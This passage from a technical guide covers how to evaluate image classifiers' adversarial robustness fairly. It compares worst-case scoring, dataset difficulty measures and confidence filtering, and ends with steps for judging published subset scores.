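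$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a r_{i,a}$$

The alternative is to calculate a score for each attack and report the lowest. Three invented inputs and two attacks show the difference:

| Input | Under attack X | Under attack Y | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The lowest score for a single attack is 67%. But an attacker can try both attacks on every input, and both fail only on input 3, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 33%. The worst-result score cannot be higher than the lowest single-attack score. Carlini and colleagues note that the two scores are often close in practice, because one strong attack usually succeeds on nearly every input where the others do.

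The method also gives each defence a single score based on all the attacks, which prevents confusing comparisons where one defence does better against attack X and the other against attack Y. Looking at individual inputs can reveal a weak attack. If Y used only the model's outputs and X used its gradients, Y's success on input 1, where X failed, would suggest that the gradients were misleading, even though the two averages are equal. RobustBench's warning automates this check.

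Each attack adds little computation if it runs only on the inputs that the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. The method is less suitable for randomised defences, which may mislabel an input by chance during any one of the attacks.

Taking the worst result doesn't stop an author from choosing favorable inputs, because the formula averages over whatever inputs the author supplies. An author who tests only input 3 can follow the advice exactly and still report 100%. Adding attacks leaves fewer successes to choose from, but it doesn't restrict which ones the author chooses.

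### Scores for the difficulty of a dataset

Another approach is to measure how difficult the test inputs are and report that alongside the defence's score. Pestana and colleagues propose three scores for a set of images, each calculated for a particular attack and network:

- The ARD score (adversarial robust dataset) is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under attack at a given budget.
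- The AMP score (adversarial minimum perturbation) is the budget at which a chosen share of the labels has changed. The program starts at zero and raises the budget in small steps until it reaches that share.
- The ADF score (adversarial defence-friendly) is the share of images that a given defence recovers after an attack.

They calculated the scores for sets of photographs that had survived the attacks used for selection and for sets of "non-robust" photographs. The table gives the results for the first set of each kind, using PGD:

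| Score | VGG-16, non-robust | VGG-16, selected | ResNet-50, non-robust | ResNet-50, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD at ε = 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| AMP for half the images | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| ADF with ResUpNet at ε = 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

A reader could compare a published subset's ARD score with the full test set's. A much higher score on the subset would show that its images are unusually easy to defend. This comparison needs a suitable perturbation budget. On undefended networks, the non-robust sets had ARD scores of only 0.03 to 0.08 at ε = 0.01 and almost zero at larger budgets. Scores this low can't fall much further, so an evaluator should use a smaller budget, or a more robust network that succeeds on about half the images.

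The definitions and published values also have problems. The ARD score compares the labels before and after the attack without checking whether either is correct, so an image that keeps the same wrong label counts as robust. The printed steps for the ADF score leave out the defence, although the text describes one. The ARD and AMP scores also don't always agree. On the first selected set, 18% of images kept their label on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.04, yet the AMP score gives 0.03 as the budget at which 90% of labels have changed.

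The three non-robust sets also differ more than random sets of 5,000 images should. With ResUpNet on ResNet-50, their ADF scores at ε = 0.01 were 0.35, 0.33 and 0.22, but they should agree within about 0.02 or 0.03. The sets may have been much smaller, as the accuracies in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* also suggest. The scores are a reasonable idea, but these results are not good reference values for judging other datasets.

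Someone who knows which network and attack a reader will use can also choose a subset that passes, just as the 1,000 inputs above gave B a normal score.

### Removing the easiest and hardest images

Ozbulak and colleagues tried to make scores more stable by removing the images that the classifier was most and least certain about. For each image, they divided the classifier's second-highest predicted probability by its highest. A ratio near 1 means that the classifier was almost undecided between two labels. They sorted the images by this ratio, removed those at both ends and drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 images each from the rest.

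The gap between the highest and lowest transfer rates fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points. The gap in average L2 size fell from 1.01 to 0.71, and the gap in average L∞ size from 0.03 to 0.01. The method takes little compute because it needs only the classifier's output on unaltered images.

The smaller gaps in perturbation size are expected, since removing extreme images reduces the spread of the average size. The fall in the transfer gap is harder to explain. When each result is 0 or 1, the mix of easy and hard images doesn't affect the error of a random draw at a given average rate. Removing a quarter of the images from each end and leaving the average near 44.7% should therefore still give a gap of about 11.5 points. A gap of 7.6 points would need a transfer rate of about 12% or 88%. Ozbulak and colleagues report only a slight fall in average transfer, so the 7.6 points may come from a pair of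 networks with a much lower rate.

When the filter removed equal numbers of images from both ends of the confidence range, average transfer fell slightly and average perturbation size rose slightly, so the remaining images were a little harder to attack than the original set. A defence tested on them would be scored only on images of middling confidence, and its score could be too high for the full test set. The filter also removes the fragile images that a real attacker would look for first.

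Confidence separates easy images from hard ones on average, but it is an unreliable guide to the difficulty of many individual images. The correlation between the probability ratio and the number of successful transfers was 0.58 for PGD and 0.42 for another of the three attacks. Pestana and colleagues compared a related measure, the gap between the top two labels, on easy and hard photographs and found that it was larger for many of the hard ones.

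An author could also choose the cut-off, or the network that supplies the probabilities, after seeing which gives the best score. Users of this method should fix both in advance and also report the score on the unfiltered inputs.

### Reporting accuracy by difficulty level

An evaluator can keep all the inputs and report a separate score for each level of difficulty. They first attack several public reference models and sort the inputs by how many of the models fail on each one. They then report the new defence's accuracy at each level, along with that level's share of the full test set.

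In this invented example, a published subset contains too many easy inputs:

| Level | Share of full set | Share of published subset | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Overall | 60% robust accuracy | 78% robust accuracy | |

A reader who has only the subset's results can recover the 60% by weighting each of the three accuracies by its level's share of the full set. This works if the subset's inputs at each level are a fair sample of that level. If an author chose only hard inputs that the model got right, the reported accuracy on hard inputs would be 100%, and reweighting would make the error larger.

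Smaller groups also have larger margins of error. If 1,000 inputs are split equally into four levels, a score of 60% on one level has a margin of about 6 points, compared with 3 points for the whole subset. Sorting the inputs requires attacking the reference models on the full test set, though one research team can do this and publish the levels.

An input's difficulty level depends on which models and attacks the evaluator uses. Bosman and colleagues found that how easily a digit could be attacked correlated only moderately between undefended networks. Croce and colleagues found that results also depend on the type of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, models had especially low robust accuracy on deer when the budget limited the largest pixel change, but not when it limited the L2 size. The same input may be hard in one test and medium in another, so an evaluator should name the reference models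 and keep the levels fixed when comparing defences.

### Which safeguard prevents which fault

A dash means that the safeguard has little or no effect on that fault.

| Safeguard | Random error | Best of several draws | Outcome-based selection | Choice of ε | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | Removes it for that set | Prevents | Prevents | – | May make it worse by using up computing time |
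| Fixed public list | Same inputs for everyone, so much of it cancels in comparisons | Prevents, but allows tuning to the list | Prevents, if someone else made the list | – | – |
| Random draw, seed set first | Makes it measurable | Prevents | Prevents | – | – |
| Outside evaluator who sets the test | – | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Reduces |
| Confidence interval | Measures | – | – | – | – |
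| Paired comparison | Reduces it in differences | – | – | – | – |
| Results for every input in the full set | Measures | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes, if given for several budgets | Can reveal |
| Worst attack for each input | – | – | – | – | Reduces |
| Robustness curve | – | – | – | Exposes | Can reveal |
| Dataset difficulty scores | – | Detects unusually easy draws | Detects some cases | – | – |
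| Removing extreme images | Reduces it for perturbation sizes | – | Limits some cases | – | – |
| Accuracy by difficulty level | Reduces slightly | Reduces | Corrects the mix of levels only | – | – |

No single safeguard prevents all five faults. When a defence takes a lot of compute to evaluate, a practical combination is a random draw of test inputs with a seed set in advance, a strong adaptive attack, a robustness curve and the release of every result. When evaluation takes little compute, the full test set can replace the random draw.

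### How to read a published subset score

Suppose a paper reports a robust accuracy of 72% on 500 CIFAR-10 images and a clean accuracy of 90% on the full test set. A reader who has nothing else can proceed as follows:

1. Check the denominator. If the 500 images include only those that the model labelled correctly before the attack, multiply by the clean accuracy. The estimate for all images is then about 65%.

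2. Turn the percentage into a count. Here 72% is 360 images. A score such as 72.1% would not be a whole number of images, so it must be an average over several runs or have a different denominator.

3. Look for the selection rule. If the authors drew the 500 images at random and fixed the draw in advance, the score on all 10,000 is probably between 68% and 76%.

4. If the paper gives no rule, calculate the range that is possible without trusting the selection. With $k$ successes on $n$ of $N$ inputs, the full-set score $p$ satisfies

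$$\frac{k}{N} \le p \le \frac{k+N-n}{N}$$

Here the possible range is 3.6% to 98.6%, and the clean accuracy lowers the upper limit to 90%. The true score is probably not near either end, but the published score alone can't rule that out. A subset of 8,000 images with a score of 75% would narrow the range to 60%–80%.

5. See whether the paper tests other defences on the same images, and compare those scores with their full-set scores on a leaderboard. If they are all several points higher on the subset, its images are probably easy. Normal scores are reassuring but don't rule out selection in favour of the new defence.

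6. For a claim that one defence beats another, look for the number of images on which only one of them succeeds. If the paper doesn't give it, treat a lead of less than about 4 points on 500 shared images as uncertain.

7. Check the attack and the budget. Look for later papers that attacked the same defence, and use the lowest score at the same budget. If the paper has a robustness curve, it should fall to the level of guessing at large budgets. Carlini and colleagues point out that changing each pixel by up to half of the full scale can turn any image solid grey, so a higher score at that budget means that the attack is failing.

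8. If the result matters and the model is available, draw a new random 500 images and run the same attack. Two honest random subsets of this size usually score within 6 points of each other. If the published subset had inflated the score by 10 points, the new test would probably show it.
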